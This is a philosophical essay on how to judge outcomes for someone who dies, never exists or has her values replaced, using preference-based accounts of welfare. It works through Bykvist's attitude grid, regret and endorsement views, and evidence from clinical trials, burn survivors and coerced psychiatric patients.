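# Evaluating outcomes in which the person whose values are consulted no longer exists

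## The question and how to set it out

A woman whose kidneys have failed can stay on dialysis and live for some years, or stop and die within weeks. To find out which outcome is better for her, most people would start by asking her, and many theories in philosophy and economics build on that idea. They hold, for example, that an outcome is good for a person if she wants it, or if she would approve of it after thinking it over. These theories are easiest to apply when the person will be around to have an opinion whichever option she takes. But if this woman stops dialysis, a few months later she will no longer exist to regret or endorse the decision.

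A similar problem arises when a couple decide whether to have a child, since there would be no child to consult if they chose not to. It also arises, less obviously, when dementia or a religious conversion would leave someone with values she now rejects. She could still be asked afterwards, but her answers may not be the ones that should count. Philosophers have discussed the problem at length in work on death and future people. Health economists and doctors face it in practice, as do the designers of value learners, which are AI systems that infer what people want and act on those inferences.

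### Preference and welfare

The *evaluator* is the person whose preferences or judgments are used to rank outcomes. In the dialysis case, the evaluator is the patient. An *outcome* is everything that would follow from taking an option, and philosophers often call a complete outcome a possible world. To have a *preference* is to favor one outcome over another. *Welfare*, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, distinguishes welfare from how morally good a life is and from how much it improves the world.

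The claim that the patient prefers to stop dialysis is about her attitudes. The claim that stopping is better for her is about her welfare, and it could be false even if she does prefer to stop. Perhaps she wants to stop only to spare her daughter years of hospital visits. Heathwood illustrates the gap with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagines meeting a stranger with an apparently fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. They never meet again, and the stranger recovers without Parfit hearing of it. Parfit has got what he wanted, but it is hard to believe that his own life has gone any better. (Some desire theorists do accept that it has, a little.)

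Heathwood's case of Henry suggests a reason to consult the person's attitudes. Henry reads in a philosophy book that knowledge is one of the basic goods of life, so he learns a great deal about insects. He doesn't enjoy or care about this knowledge, and he never will. Many people judge that he has gained nothing. If they are right, a benefit apparently has to connect in some way with what the person wants, likes or cares about.

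Theorists disagree about which of a person's attitudes determine what is good for her, and three kinds of account matter for these cases. On a regret-based account, an outcome is worse the more she would later wish things had gone differently. On a reflective-endorsement account, an outcome is good for her if she would approve of it on reflection. On an informed-desire account, her good is what she would want, or want for herself, if she were fully informed and rational.

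### The attitude grid

What a person wants can depend on which life she ends up leading. Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, describes someone who would rather be single if she married and married if she stayed single. Bykvist sets out such cases in a table called the *attitude grid*. Each row shows the person's attitudes in one possible world towards her life in every world, so each column shows all her possible attitudes towards one life. A positive number means she favours the life, a negative number means she disfavours it, and zero means she is neutral. Within a row, she prefers the life with the greater number.

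One of Bykvist's grids, with the two lives relabelled A and B, shows how far "preferred by her" can drift from "better for her":

| | Life A | Life B |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if she leads A | 0 | −2 |
| Her attitudes if she leads B | 8 | 6 |

She prefers A to B whichever life she leads. But she would be neutral about A if she led it, and she would favour B if she led it. Bykvist concludes that B is better for her. In general, the proposal is to compare only the entries on the diagonal, where she judges the life she is leading (here 0 against 6), and to ignore her attitudes to lives she is not leading. This assumes that the strength of her attitudes can be compared across worlds. Bykvist defends the assumption by arguing that people make such comparisons all the time, for instance when they say that Jane loves John more than Jake loves Kath.

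Bykvist also simplifies by assuming that the person holds each attitude with the same strength throughout her life, that the attitudes concern whole lives, and that the lives all have the same duration. Every cell must contain a number, which excludes worlds where she does not exist or has no preferences, and worlds towards which she has no attitude. These restrictions are sensible for studying marriages and careers, but a choice about dialysis violates the requirements of equal duration and full cells.

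Suppose that the patient stays on dialysis in world 1 and dies in world 2. World 3 is a life with a transplanted kidney, and no donor can be found, so it is not an option. With invented numbers, her grid might look like this:

| | World 1: she lives | World 2: she dies | World 3: unavailable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes in world 1 | 3 | −8 | 9 |
| Her attitudes in world 2, after the choice takes effect | | | |

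World 3 needs no row because she cannot get there, though she can still wish for it from world 1. The −8 is also her opinion in world 1, where she is alive and judging her own death. Bykvist's diagonal rule would compare the 3 with her opinion of world 2 from inside world 2, but she is dead in that world and has no opinion there.

### Three ways an evaluator can be missing

A person's attitudes end when she dies, but there is a record of them. She may have talked to her doctor or written instructions, and her earlier attitudes at least belonged to the person whose welfare is at stake. It is a further question whether they have any authority over a time when she no longer holds them, and another whether the Epicureans are right that death cannot be bad for the person who dies.

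Someone who never exists has no attitudes at any time, so we cannot consult her earlier ones. Her would-be parents have preferences about her, but Bykvist rejects using actual people's preferences to compare two possible lives for a child who was never conceived, on the grounds that only a person's own preferences can ultimately determine her welfare. If that is right, the parents' wishes can explain why they did or did not have the child, but they cannot replace the child's own evaluation.

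Replacement is harder to spot because no row is empty. A person with other values answers in her place. Bykvist (2022), in *Wellbeing and Changing Attitudes Across Time*, lists Alzheimer's disease, religious conversion, becoming a parent and growing old among the events that can change someone's fundamental attitudes. Most people would let a new parent speak for herself. They are less comfortable letting the man speak for himself in a case from Thomas Nagel that Heathwood discusses, where a brain injury reduces an intelligent man to the mental condition of a contented infant. A custodian satisfies all his remaining desires, and he doesn't mind his condition. Nagel thinks most people would still regard the injury as a severe misfortune for him. The injured man's life could score very well on the diagonal rule. One can doubt that verdict without settling whether he is literally the same person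 as before, since the doubt is about whose values should be used to rate his life.

The boundaries between these cases are not sharp. Advancing dementia might first give a person new values and later leave her with hardly any. Someone in a permanent coma exists but holds no attitudes, so her row is blank, just as it would be if she had died.

### What a blank entry means

Anyone who wants a verdict from a grid with a blank cell has to decide how to treat the blank. It can count as zero, which treats having no attitude as being neutral. It can count as undefined, which leaves nothing to compare. Or the number can come from another source, such as the patient herself at an earlier time or in another world, a relative, a doctor, or the person who replaces her.

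Under the diagonal rule, the dialysis patient's life scores 3. If the blank counts as zero, living is better for her by 3 points. If her world 1 rating of death, −8, fills the blank, living is better by 11. If the blank is undefined, there is no verdict. The zero reading and the filled reading agree here only because she rates living above zero. If dialysis were harder on her, she might rate living at −2 and still rate death at −8. Death would then be better on the zero reading and living would be better on the filled reading, even though her attitudes are the same in both calculations.

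The zero reading can also favour death at the original numbers if the test is regret. In world 1 she would wish for the transplant, and her regret would be 6, the gap between 9 and 3. Death is a row of zeros, which contains no regret. Someone minimising her regret would therefore let her die, although she prefers living to dying by 11 points.

Philosophers have also reached different verdicts from a single blank row in published cases. Bykvist adapts the grid to different times within one life and describes a writer who finishes her great work and then falls into a coma, during which she has no attitudes. Before the coma, she rates that period of her life at 1 and the later period, when her manuscript is sent off and published, at 2. Her row for the coma is blank, so Bykvist's diagonal rule gives no comparison between the periods. Bykvist adds in a footnote that if existing without attitudes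 counts as neutral welfare, the earlier period is better for her, 1 against 0. A theory on which things are good for her because she favours them, no matter when she does so, makes the later period better, 2 against 1. Bykvist rejects this last verdict about the coma period but allows that the completed project should add something to the value of her life as a whole.

Moreno (2025), in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?*, replies that the grid can answer two separate questions. How well off a person is during a period depends on all the attitudes she holds then, so one adds along the row. How good a period is for her, as something she cares about, depends on her attitudes toward it at every time in her life, so one adds down the column. Moreno's examples have no blanks, but in the writer's grid the row for the coma is blank while the column contains a 2. A period could therefore be good for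 her even if there is no fact about how well off she is in it. That would help with death, where an earlier self has left an opinion, but not with a person who never exists, whose whole grid is blank.

Neil Feit has argued for assigning the dead a welfare level of zero rather than treating their level as undefined. Carlson and Johansson (2017) set out his argument and dispute it in *Well-Being without Being?*. Suppose that welfare is a matter of pleasure and pain. A living person who feels neither has a welfare level of zero. The dead and people who never exist also feel neither, so by parity their level is zero too. Carlson and Johansson answer that the absence of pleasure and pain may yield zero only if the person exists, and whether existence is needed is the point in dispute. Most other scales seem to need it. Michael Jackson now has neither assets nor debts, but he has no level of wealth,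 since it would be odd to conclude that he is poorer than most living Americans and richer than those in debt.

They also point out that the argument gives zero only because of the theory of welfare that Feit uses for illustration. If a person with no friends and no knowledge has negative welfare, as some theories may imply, then by the same reasoning somebody who never exists is badly off, which is absurd. The objection is a strong one, because it suggests that reading a blank as zero already takes a view about what makes lives go well. For people who never exist, Bykvist (2007), in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence*, defends the undefined reading outright: nothing has value for you if you do not exist, "not even neutral value". Melinda Roberts and Matthew Adler take the opposite side and assign such a person zero, according to *Better to be than not to be?*

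Medical statisticians face the same problem in real data. In a clinical trial that measures quality of life, some patients die before the final questionnaire. Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, distinguish this from ordinary missing data, because a patient who has died has no quality of life to record, while a living patient who skips the questionnaire does.

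The same data can give very different results depending on how an analysis treats patients who have died. In *The role of the estimand framework in the analysis of patient-reported outcomes*, Thomassen, Roychoudhury and colleagues (2024) reanalysed a lung cancer trial in which 876 patients received the same drug and rated their quality of life from 0 to 100 every few weeks. When the researchers averaged only over patients still alive, the score rose after treatment began and then declined slightly. When they gave dead patients a score of 0, the average fell fast, since by about 27 months an estimated 43% of patients were still alive. When they used a statistical model to extend each dead patient's scores as though the patient had lived, the averages were lower than those of the living. Thomassen and colleagues regard the score of 0 as highly debatable, because patients have no quality of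 life after death, and they prefer to report the average among the living alongside the survival rate.

The reading does not always matter so much. Pham and colleagues compared two schedules of radiotherapy in 686 patients with advanced cancer, about 39% of whom had died by the eighth week. They tried giving the dead a score of 0, their last score before death, or an imagined score had they survived, and also tried an analysis meant to capture only patients who would have survived under either schedule. The estimated difference between the schedules stayed between roughly 3 and 4 points out of 100, and they could not rule out a difference of zero in any analysis. But about as many patients died under one schedule as under the other, so the score given to death affected both sides of the comparison almost equally, whereas in the dialysis patient's choice death is on only one side.

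## Judging by later regret

Someone facing a hard choice often asks which option she would regret. On a regret-based account, the answer measures how good each outcome is for her. Bykvist considers and rejects a simple formula of this kind. It adds a *regret factor* to the person's attitude towards the life she leads. The regret factor is her attitude towards that life minus her attitude towards the alternative she ranks highest, or zero if she ranks nothing above her own life.

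The dialysis patient rated dialysis at 3, death at −8 and the unavailable transplant at 9, so her life on dialysis scores 3 + (3 − 9) = −3. If she dies, her score depends on how one interprets her blank row in the attitude grid.

| Reading of the blank row | Score if she lives | Score if she dies | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three zeros | −3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Dying |
| Her opinions while alive (3, −8, 9) | −3 | −8 + (−8 − 9) = −25 | Living |
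| Undefined | −3 | None | No verdict |

Death scores better than a life she likes if the blank row is treated as zeros. Filling that row with her opinions from when she is alive reverses the result, but it assigns her 17 points of regret at a time when she is dead and cannot regret anything.

Minimising regret alone, which also favoured death on the zero reading, is a harsher rule than the formula. Under the formula, a life she favours ranks below death only if she rates some alternative more than twice as highly. Under the regret-only rule, any life with the slightest regret ranks below death, so a patient who rated dialysis at 50 and a transplant at 51 would be better off dead than on dialysis.

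Bykvist doesn't specify how much weight regret should get, so one could give it less. At half weight, living and dying tie at 0 for the dialysis patient, and at any lower weight living ranks higher. But however small the weight, a sufficiently attractive alternative makes dying rank higher again.

### Regret where nobody dies

If the patient had never heard of transplants, she would rank no option above dialysis, and her life would score 3. It is odd for the choice between dialysis and death to depend on her opinion of transplants.

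Bykvist raises the same objection in a case where nobody dies. Suppose that a woman would be neutral about life A and rate life B at 20, whichever of the two she led. B looks clearly better for her. Now add a life C, possibly one that nobody could bring about, which she would rate at 0 if she led A and at 100 if she led B. Her regret factor is −20 in A and −80 in B, so A scores −20 and B scores −60. B now ranks below A and counts as a bad life for her, though she would strongly favour it while living it.

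A defender of the formula could count only the alternatives that a person can choose, which would return the score of the dialysis patient's life to 3. But some people always prefer the option they turned down. Suppose she can have dialysis at home or in hospital, and will rate whichever she picks at 3 and the other at 9. Both options then score −3, so a row of zeros scores higher than either.

Bykvist thinks a more pressing objection is that the regret factor seems redundant. The philosopher Dennis McKerlie describes someone who is satisfied with his career but deeply regrets never having written a book that expressed his best ideas. That regret does seem to affect how well his life goes, but the numbers in the grid represent attitudes towards whole lives, so his rating already covers having this career while feeling this regret. Likewise, the dialysis patient's 3 already reflects whatever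 she suffers from wishing for a kidney, so subtracting 6 counts that suffering twice.

Perhaps the gap between 3 and 9 stands for a frustrated preference rather than a painful feeling. Bykvist replies that if the absence of a better life causes no unwanted feelings, it is hard to see how it makes the actual life worse. Missing something good is different from having something bad happen. If this is right, the regret factor should go, and the patient's life scores 3 again. Death then no longer ranks above it on the zero reading, although the entry for death is still blank.

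### Excluding death, or asking in advance

Someone who wants to keep the regret test could apply it only to outcomes in which the person is alive to feel regret. This excludes death and leaves dialysis as the only outcome, so the test would select dialysis even if she rated it at −20 and hated every day of it. In practice, this means always choosing survival. One could instead say that the test doesn't apply when one of the outcomes is death, but then it can't help her choose.

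Excluding death causes a different problem when death is only a risk. Suppose an operation kills nine patients in ten and gives the tenth a life she rates at 9, with nothing ranked above it. If the deaths are excluded, the operation scores 9 and dialysis scores −3, so the operation looks far better. A trial report would make a similar mistake if it gave the average quality of life among surviving patients but not how many survived.

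Another repair is to use the regret the dialysis patient anticipates before she decides. White (2017), in *Revelatory Regret and the Standpoint of the Agent*, points out that this can mean two things: a person can regret now something she is going to do, or she can expect to regret it later. If the patient tries to predict how she will feel after her death, the accurate prediction is that she will feel nothing, which gives the row of zeros again. She can feel dismay now at the thought of dying, and her −8 records something like that. Since she rates living at 3, this version favours living, but it relies on her present preferences and no longer uses later regret.

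White also gives reasons to doubt predictions of regret in general. People can be ignorant of what they value, and what they value can change. His example of such ignorance is Mr Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*, who refuses to consider a relationship with a colleague and learns how much she mattered to him only when his heart breaks years later, too late. A patient who wrongly expects to hate life on dialysis can also discover her mistake if she tries it, but if she stops because she wrongly believes that is what she really wants, she may die without discovering it.

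There may be a reason to care about anticipated regret even if it is not an accurate forecast. Schroeder (2019), in *Why You'll Regret Not Reading This Paper*, argues that its role in major life decisions makes sense because narrative matters to how people understand themselves. A patient might then give weight to the thought that her life would end with something important unfinished, which is a real concern she has now rather than a prediction of later regret.

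### Whether being glad afterwards justifies a choice

Later attitudes might be useful as evidence even if they are not what makes an outcome good. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, Harman (2009) describes deciding whether to work on a paper or go to a film. She realises that if she works, she will be glad tomorrow that she did, and concludes that she should. Being glad here means preferring what happened to the alternative, whether or not one feels happy about it.

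This reasoning looks good, but a fourteen-year-old could use it to decide to have a baby, since if she conceives now, she will love her child and be glad that he exists. The parents of a deaf baby could use it to refuse a cochlear implant, a device that would let him hear speech, because they will love the deaf adult he becomes and will not wish him different. Harman thinks both conclusions are wrong, and she tries to explain why the reasoning works for the paper but not in these cases. She sets aside cases where the later gladness would rest on misleading evidence or on a drug that warps the person's judgment, and holds that the young mother's preference for having had her child would be entirely reasonable.

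The reasoning seems to rely on a principle that Harman calls *Reflection for Desires*. According to this principle, a person should now prefer something to be the case if she reasonably believes that she will later reasonably prefer it, and that she will then be no worse informed and no worse at judging value than she is now. Some philosophers defend a similar principle for beliefs, on which a person should treat her future self as an expert if that self will be at least as well placed to know.

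Harman argues that the principle for desires is false even if the one for beliefs is true. Beliefs always aim at the truth, and the truth about a given matter does not change. But what it is reasonable to prefer can change, because it depends partly on whom one loves. Once the child exists, his mother's love for him makes it reasonable for her to prefer that she had him, even if she recognises that her life would have gone better had she waited. Before she conceives, there is no such child for her to love, so she does not yet have that reason.

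The fourteen-year-old would also be glad if she waited, because she would love whichever child she had later. Harman denies that this makes both choices reasonable, since the girl's life would go so much better if she waited. Choosing the option she would be *more* glad about does not help either. Harman imagines Mary, who has four children and is barely making ends meet. A fifth child would leave Mary and the other four considerably worse off. If she had the child, she would find the thought of his not existing unbearable, whereas if she did not, she would be only mildly glad that she had been prudent. Her stronger attitude would support the worse choice, and any method that compares the strength of people's approval across the lives they might lead could make the same mistake.

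Harman still accepts the reasoning in some cases. Working on the paper really is better, which explains both why the writer should do it and why she will be glad she did. Such gladness is a good but fallible sign that a choice is better, except when it would come from love for a particular person or from being unable to identify with the person one would otherwise have become.

These exceptions affect birth and death differently. A child's parents come to love him only after he exists. The dialysis patient already loves her daughter, so if she is later glad to have had more time with her, that gladness will come from an attachment she has now. Harman's objection is therefore weaker in her case than in the case of a patient whose later gladness would come from a marriage or a career that he cannot yet imagine.

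### Comparing both futures

In *Transforming Others*, Howard (2015) agrees that the argument against the implant is a bad one, but for a different reason. Howard thinks the parents go wrong by predicting how their child will feel about one choice and ignoring how he would feel about the other. Howard does not accept that it is worse to be deaf, and sees nothing especially misleading about attitudes that grow out of a transformed life.

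Howard mainly asks when a parent may make a choice on a child's behalf. An old clown from a circus family recalled on television, with apparent approval, that his father had broken his legs in childhood so that he would walk comically. Even if the father could predict this approval, that obviously did not make the act permissible, and Howard gives a reason that the father could accept. The injury narrowed the boy's options, so his later approval might be an *adaptive preference*, one that has adjusted to what is still possible. If his father had left him alone, the son would have been glad of that too, and nobody would have had grounds to distrust his gladness.

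Howard therefore replaces the one-sided prediction with a two-sided test. A person's future attitudes justify an action if she would reasonably be glad it was done and would reasonably have regretted it not being done. The test does not compare how glad each choice would make her. It does not settle the implant case, because the child would reasonably be glad either way, so the parents have to decide on other grounds.

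With life-saving treatment, the test can apply only if the patient survives. A doctor may predict that she will be glad of the treatment or that she will regret being kept alive, but if she dies, she can neither regret the lack of treatment nor be glad that it stopped. Someone could instead imagine her looking back on her own death, but those imagined attitudes would not be predictions about anyone who will exist, and they would need a different defence.

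Howard's reasoning about the clown case is hard to extend to a choice between treatment and death. Howard allows the father to choose the future in which his son's gladness is trustworthy. Since death produces no gladness, the same reasoning might favour treatment whenever survivors are reasonably glad. But it would also justify conceiving any child who would predictably be glad, since nobody is glad in the future without him, and this would bring back the fourteen-year-old's argument. Howard's own cases avoid the problem because the child exists in both futures.

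### Dax Cowart and the testimony of survivors

Howard suggests that parents can predict a child's attitudes by listening to people who have lived through something similar. Parents considering an implant can ask deaf adults with and without one, but a patient considering life-saving treatment can ask only people who survived.

Dax Cowart is the best known of these survivors. In 1973, when he was 25, a propane explosion killed his father and burned about two-thirds of Cowart's body. He lost his sight and most of his fingers. *Getting Past Dax* (Gerrek, 2018) recounts that his treatment lasted 14 months and that he repeatedly demanded that it stop. A psychiatrist judged him capable of making the decision, but his doctors continued with his mother's consent. Cowart later became a lawyer.

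In *Confronting Death*, a 1996 public dialogue, Cowart and Burt discussed whether the doctors should have let Cowart refuse treatment. Cowart said he was happy, probably happier than most people, and that he had been wrong to think his life would not be worth living. But his main reason for refusing had been the pain. Several times a year he asked himself whether, knowing how things had turned out, he would still want the freedom to refuse treatment and die. The answer was "always yes". When someone in the audience asked if he was glad the doctors had overruled him, he said no, though he believed they had meant well.

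Cowart gave grounds for two readings of his answer. He said he would not want to go through such pain again, which suggests the later happiness was not worth it to him. He also said freedom includes the right to make wrong choices, which would make the doctors' action wrong even if it was good for him. A count of survivors who are glad to be alive would include Cowart but leave out both points. Howard similarly distinguishes accepting an outcome from endorsing the decision behind it: a child whose parent gambles her college fund and wins may welcome the money and still think the bet was unjustified.

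Other survivors disagree with Cowart. Gerrek describes Andrea Rubin, who was burned over 58% of her body in 2014. While doctors kept her sedated for about two months, her friends pleaded with them to let her die, but her father consented to treatment. Rubin later said that her friends were right about what she would have wanted, but that following her wishes would have been a mistake. Gerrek also cites Brewster and colleagues, who interviewed burn patients two to nine years after their injuries. None of the patients thought that withdrawing life support would have been right in their own case, although two thought the decision should be the patient's.

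The interviews included only survivors. They left out patients who refused treatment and died, and patients who went through the pain of treatment but died anyway. Researchers can't fill this gap by finding the missing people, as they might in an ordinary survey, because those people are dead. Even if every survivor were glad, that wouldn't show that the patients who died had lost out without some way of judging their deaths.

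Survivors can correct predictions about the life that follows treatment. Cowart had expected not to want a life with his injuries, and he was wrong. Cowart and Burt agreed that an honest adviser would tell a patient in the same position about this mistake, and about the seven years it took before Cowart's life became really worth living. Cowart thought that better pain control and support might have persuaded him to accept treatment. Such testimony can change what a patient chooses or how doctors treat her, but it doesn't show that doctors may overrule her.

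### Patients treated against their will

Psychiatry has larger studies of how people later judge treatment they did not want. Some psychiatrists appeal to a "thank you" test, the idea that a patient's later gratitude shows the decision to coerce him was right. *Coercion in psychiatric care* summarises a review by Katsakou and colleagues, which found that between 33% and 81% of patients later regarded their involuntary admission as justified or their treatment as beneficial.

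*Use of Coercive Measures during Involuntary Psychiatric Admission and Treatment Outcomes* (McLaughlin, Giacco and Priebe, 2016) analysed data on 2,030 involuntary patients in 10 European countries. Three months after admission, researchers asked the patients to rate the admission from 0 (entirely wrong) to 10 (entirely right). Of the 1,353 who answered, 62.6% gave a rating above 5. The share was 57.7% among patients who had been forcibly medicated and 64.6% among the rest.

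A third of the patients gave no answer. The overall approval rate would be 42% if all of them disapproved and 75% if all of them approved. Neither figure includes the roughly half of eligible patients who never agreed to join the study. Still, most of the missing people presumably had an opinion that a better study could have recorded.

Patients can also accept that an admission was necessary without being glad of it. In *Experiences of coercion amongst involuntary mental health care users in KwaZulu-Natal*, two-thirds of the patients recognised at discharge that they had needed to be in hospital, but only a little over a third said they were pleased to have been admitted. Interview studies reviewed in *A qualitative meta-synthesis of service users’ and carers’ experiences of assessment* suggest that some patients accepted their detention partly to avoid conflict or the threat of more coercion.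 Their answers may be adaptive in much the way Howard describes.

Severe anorexia is closer to the dialysis case, because patients can die if they refuse food and treatment. In *Attitudes of patients with anorexia nervosa to compulsory treatment and coercion*, Tan, Stewart and colleagues (2010) interviewed 29 young women who had or had recently had the illness. The women considered compulsory treatment appropriate when the illness threatened a patient's life. More than half of the participants in *Severe and Enduring Eating Disorders* had undergone formal compulsory treatment. They viewed inpatient care negatively overall, but many acknowledged in retrospect that it had been necessary, especially for restoring their nutrition.

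Later gratitude is a common argument for treating such patients by force, but there is little direct evidence for it. Yan, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *Ethical issues related to restrictive practices for anorexia nervosa in young people*, found 40 papers on the ethics of the practice, only three of them empirical. More follow-up interviews would show how often survivors change their minds and whether they approve of the force or only of the result. For the European patients, one can put bounds on the approval rate by counting the missing answers first as approval and then as disapproval. Interviews could not provide such bounds here, because patients who have died have no answer to count.

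## Judging by endorsement on reflection

Doctors cannot ask a dead patient whether she approves of the outcome, but a patient can judge it before she dies. The dialysis patient could consider the decision to stop treatment now, in the weeks between stopping and dying, or after several more years on dialysis. She might give a different answer each time. Anyone who uses a reflective-endorsement account has to decide which answer counts.

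### Approval from inside a life

One option is to ask a person about a life while she is leading it. Under the principle Bykvist calls *World-Bound Well-Being*, a life is good for a person if and only if she favours it in the world where she leads it. This is attractive because it would be odd to call a life good for someone if she was indifferent to it throughout. Under a second principle, *Dominance*, one life is better for a person than another if she would prefer it whichever of the two she led.

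Bykvist shows that the two principles contradict each other, though both look safe. The woman in the earlier example would rate life A at 0 and life B at −2 if she led A, and would rate A at 8 and B at 6 if she led B. By World-Bound Well-Being, A is not good for her, because she would be neutral about it if she led it, and B is good for her, because she would favour it if she led it. So A cannot be better for her than B. But she would prefer A whichever life she led, so Dominance implies that A is better for her.

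A case in Pettigrew's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2018) suggests that Dominance is the principle to give up. A laboratory cafeteria offers two menus. On the first, the diner takes a pill that makes him love lemon sorbet, and love dark chocolate ice cream even more, and he gets the sorbet. On the second, he takes a pill that makes him hate the sorbet, and hate the ice cream slightly less, and he gets the ice cream. He will prefer ice cream to sorbet either way, so a rule like Dominance favours the second menu. But he will love his dessert on the first menu and hate it on the second, and Pettigrew thinks he should obviously choose the first.

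Dominance can also rank lives in a circle. Suppose that a woman could be a teacher, a nurse or a baker, and her preferences would depend on her job as follows:

| If she becomes a | Her order of preference |
|---|---|
| Teacher | Baker, teacher, nurse |
| Nurse | Teacher, nurse, baker |
| Baker | Nurse, baker, teacher |

A woman choosing among teaching, nursing and baking would prefer teaching to nursing whichever of those two she did, so teaching is better for her than nursing. By the same test, nursing is better for her than baking, and baking is better for her than teaching. Her preferences are consistent within each life, but these comparisons form a cycle, so she has no best option.

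Bykvist therefore gives up Dominance and keeps the *diagonal view*, a way of reading the attitude grid in which each possible self judges only the life she leads.

### Whether reflection removes the disagreement

Perhaps these people would agree with their other possible selves if they reflected properly. Bykvist considers a bachelor who wants to marry but then learns that he would not favour being married once he was. He may well lose interest. He wanted to be married only if he would still want it then, so his desire was *conditional on its own persistence*, a notion Bykvist credits to Parfit.

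Another bachelor might believe that marriage is sacred, whatever married people come to think of it. This is an ideal, and learning that he would later lose it gives him no reason to drop it now. Bykvist likewise wants to be honest in the future even if by then he is dishonest and hates honesty. So possible selves with different ideals could all be fully informed and still disagree.

Stipulating that people who reflect properly care only about what is objectively worthwhile would guarantee agreement. But as Bykvist points out, it would also make a person's approval redundant, because her good would just be whatever is worthwhile in her life.

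### Approval in the actual world

*Actualism* ranks all of a person's possible lives by the attitudes she has in the actual world. Maybe the attitudes she would have had in other worlds don't matter, since she never has them. But her choice may determine her actual attitudes. In one of Bykvist's examples, a philosopher can take a teaching post in Oxford or become a professional folk fiddler in Sweden, and will prefer whichever life he chooses. Actualism therefore ranks the philosopher's life as better for him if he moves to Oxford, and the fiddler's life as better if he moves to Sweden.

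The right choice then depends on what he chooses. He must predict what he will do before he can work out what he should do, and once he is sure of the prediction, he has nothing left to deliberate about. People who always prefer the life they turned down are in a worse position, since every choice they make will turn out to be wrong.

The dialysis patient could face either problem. Suppose that if she stays on dialysis, she will be glad she did, and if she stops, she will make peace with dying and be glad in her last weeks that she stopped. According to actualism, each option is better for her if she takes it. If instead she would panic in her last weeks after stopping, but would wish she had stopped if she stayed on dialysis, each option is worse for her if she takes it.

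An actualist can try to keep the verdicts from shifting by judging every life by the attitudes the person actually has, including lives in which her attitudes would have been different. This doesn't help the patient much, since she has to choose before she knows which attitudes she will actually have. Bykvist also objects that this version ignores what makes preference theories appealing. If the philosopher moves to Oxford, the opinion of fiddling he holds there determines how good the fiddler's life would have been, however much he would have loved that life.

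### Death and never existing

The diagonal view can also apply to a life that ends early. The dialysis patient's row for the world where she dies was blank because it covered only the time after her death. But that world also includes the years before her decision and the weeks between stopping dialysis and dying. During that time she has attitudes toward her life as a whole, including its length, and these can fill the diagonal entry.

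The result depends on when she has the attitudes used to judge each life. The two worlds share the same history until she decides, so up to then she rates life on dialysis at 3 and the shortened life at −8 in both. If these ratings fill both diagonal entries, the diagonal view just matches her present preference for dialysis. But if she would rate the shortened life at 5 in her last weeks, and that rating fills its entry instead, stopping is better for her because 5 is higher than the 3 for dialysis.

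Attitudes formed close to death may or may not express what a person values. Pettigrew describes Bill, a lifelong atheist who has always valued facing death without religion but who, terrified on his deathbed, wants a priest. Pettigrew thinks that Bill's values have not changed and that fear is tempting him to act against them. Brenda, also an atheist, converts after visiting Michelangelo's *Pietà* day after day. She is fatally injured in a car accident on her way home and asks for a priest. Pettigrew takes her request to express her new values. The patient's rating of 5 could similarly reflect settled acceptance or exhaustion, and the number alone isn't enough to tell which.

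Someone who dies suddenly has no last weeks in which to form an opinion of their life as a whole. A man who dies in his sleep at 50 may have rated his life highly, but he probably assumed it would last another thirty years. The relevant question is whether he would have approved of a life that ended at 50. He could have reflected on that while he was alive, even if he never did. World-Bound Well-Being might imply that his life was good for him, because he would have favoured even a life of fifty years. His death could still have harmed him, since he might have favoured a longer life much more.

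Someone who never exists has no earlier attitudes to use in place of the missing ones. World-Bound Well-Being implies at most that never existing is not good for her, since she doesn't favour it. On Bykvist's definitions, it is not bad or neutral for her either, because she would have to disfavour it or have a neutral attitude to it. The diagonal view therefore has nothing to compare with the life she would have had. Dominance doesn't apply either, because it requires a preference in both worlds.

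Actualism gives a verdict only if the person is born. If a couple have a daughter who is glad to exist, her actual attitudes rank her life above never existing. If they don't have her, she has no actual attitudes, so nothing was better or worse for her. This is harder to accept if the daughter would wish she had never been born. If her parents have her, never existing would have been better for her, but if they decide not to have her, actualism implies that their decision is not better for anyone.

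### A contented successor

Imagine a woman who has campaigned for prisoners' rights throughout her adult life. A drug would permanently end her concern for prisoners and leave her delighted to spend her days gardening. Her attitudes to the two lives, with invented numbers, are these:

| | Life without the drug | Life with the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Her attitudes if she never takes it | 7 | −6 |
| Her attitudes after taking it | 1 | 9 |

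Both lives are acceptable according to World-Bound Well-Being, and Dominance doesn't rank them because her preference reverses. According to actualism, taking the drug is better for her if she takes it and worse if she doesn't. On that view, someone who slipped it into her coffee could truthfully say he had made her life better. The diagonal view also ranks taking the drug higher, by 9 to 7.

The gardener's approval may be sincere and reasonable without being good evidence that the drug benefited her, since she may approve only because she can't identify with the person she would otherwise have been. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, recommends checking for this by asking people what they base their judgment on. The gardener gives evidence about her life if she describes what she enjoys about her days, but not if she only says that she can't imagine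 being that angry campaigner.

The 9 is also too simple as a score for the drugged life, since the campaigner strongly disfavours that life in the years before she takes the drug. In a footnote, Bykvist allows that a life can be good even if it isn't favoured at all times, provided the favoured stretches make up for the disfavoured ones. If her adult life runs from 20 to 80, she takes the drug at 50, and every year counts equally, then thirty years at −6 and thirty at 9 average 1.5, far below the 7 she would have without the drug. But if she takes it before she turns 28, the average rises above 7, so replacing her is apparently better for her if it happens early enough to leave few years in which she objects.

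One might deny that the gardener is the same person as the campaigner. The 9 would then belong to someone else, and the campaigner's life would have ended when she took the drug, with a rating of −6. But the same worry arises with much smaller changes, which nobody would say create a new person. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, discusses Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein's test for when governments may steer their citizens' choices, which is whether people are better off as judged by themselves. L. A. Paul and Sunstein point out that people may approve afterwards only because the policy has changed their values.

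### Requiring both selves to agree

A natural response is to require approval both before and after the change. The drug fails this test because the campaigner rejects it. Pettigrew's character Giang values seriousness in everything, but he would like to value it slightly less and enjoy frivolity more, as his friend Gail does. He expects that spending time with her will change him in this way, and the change would pass the test if he also approved of it afterwards.

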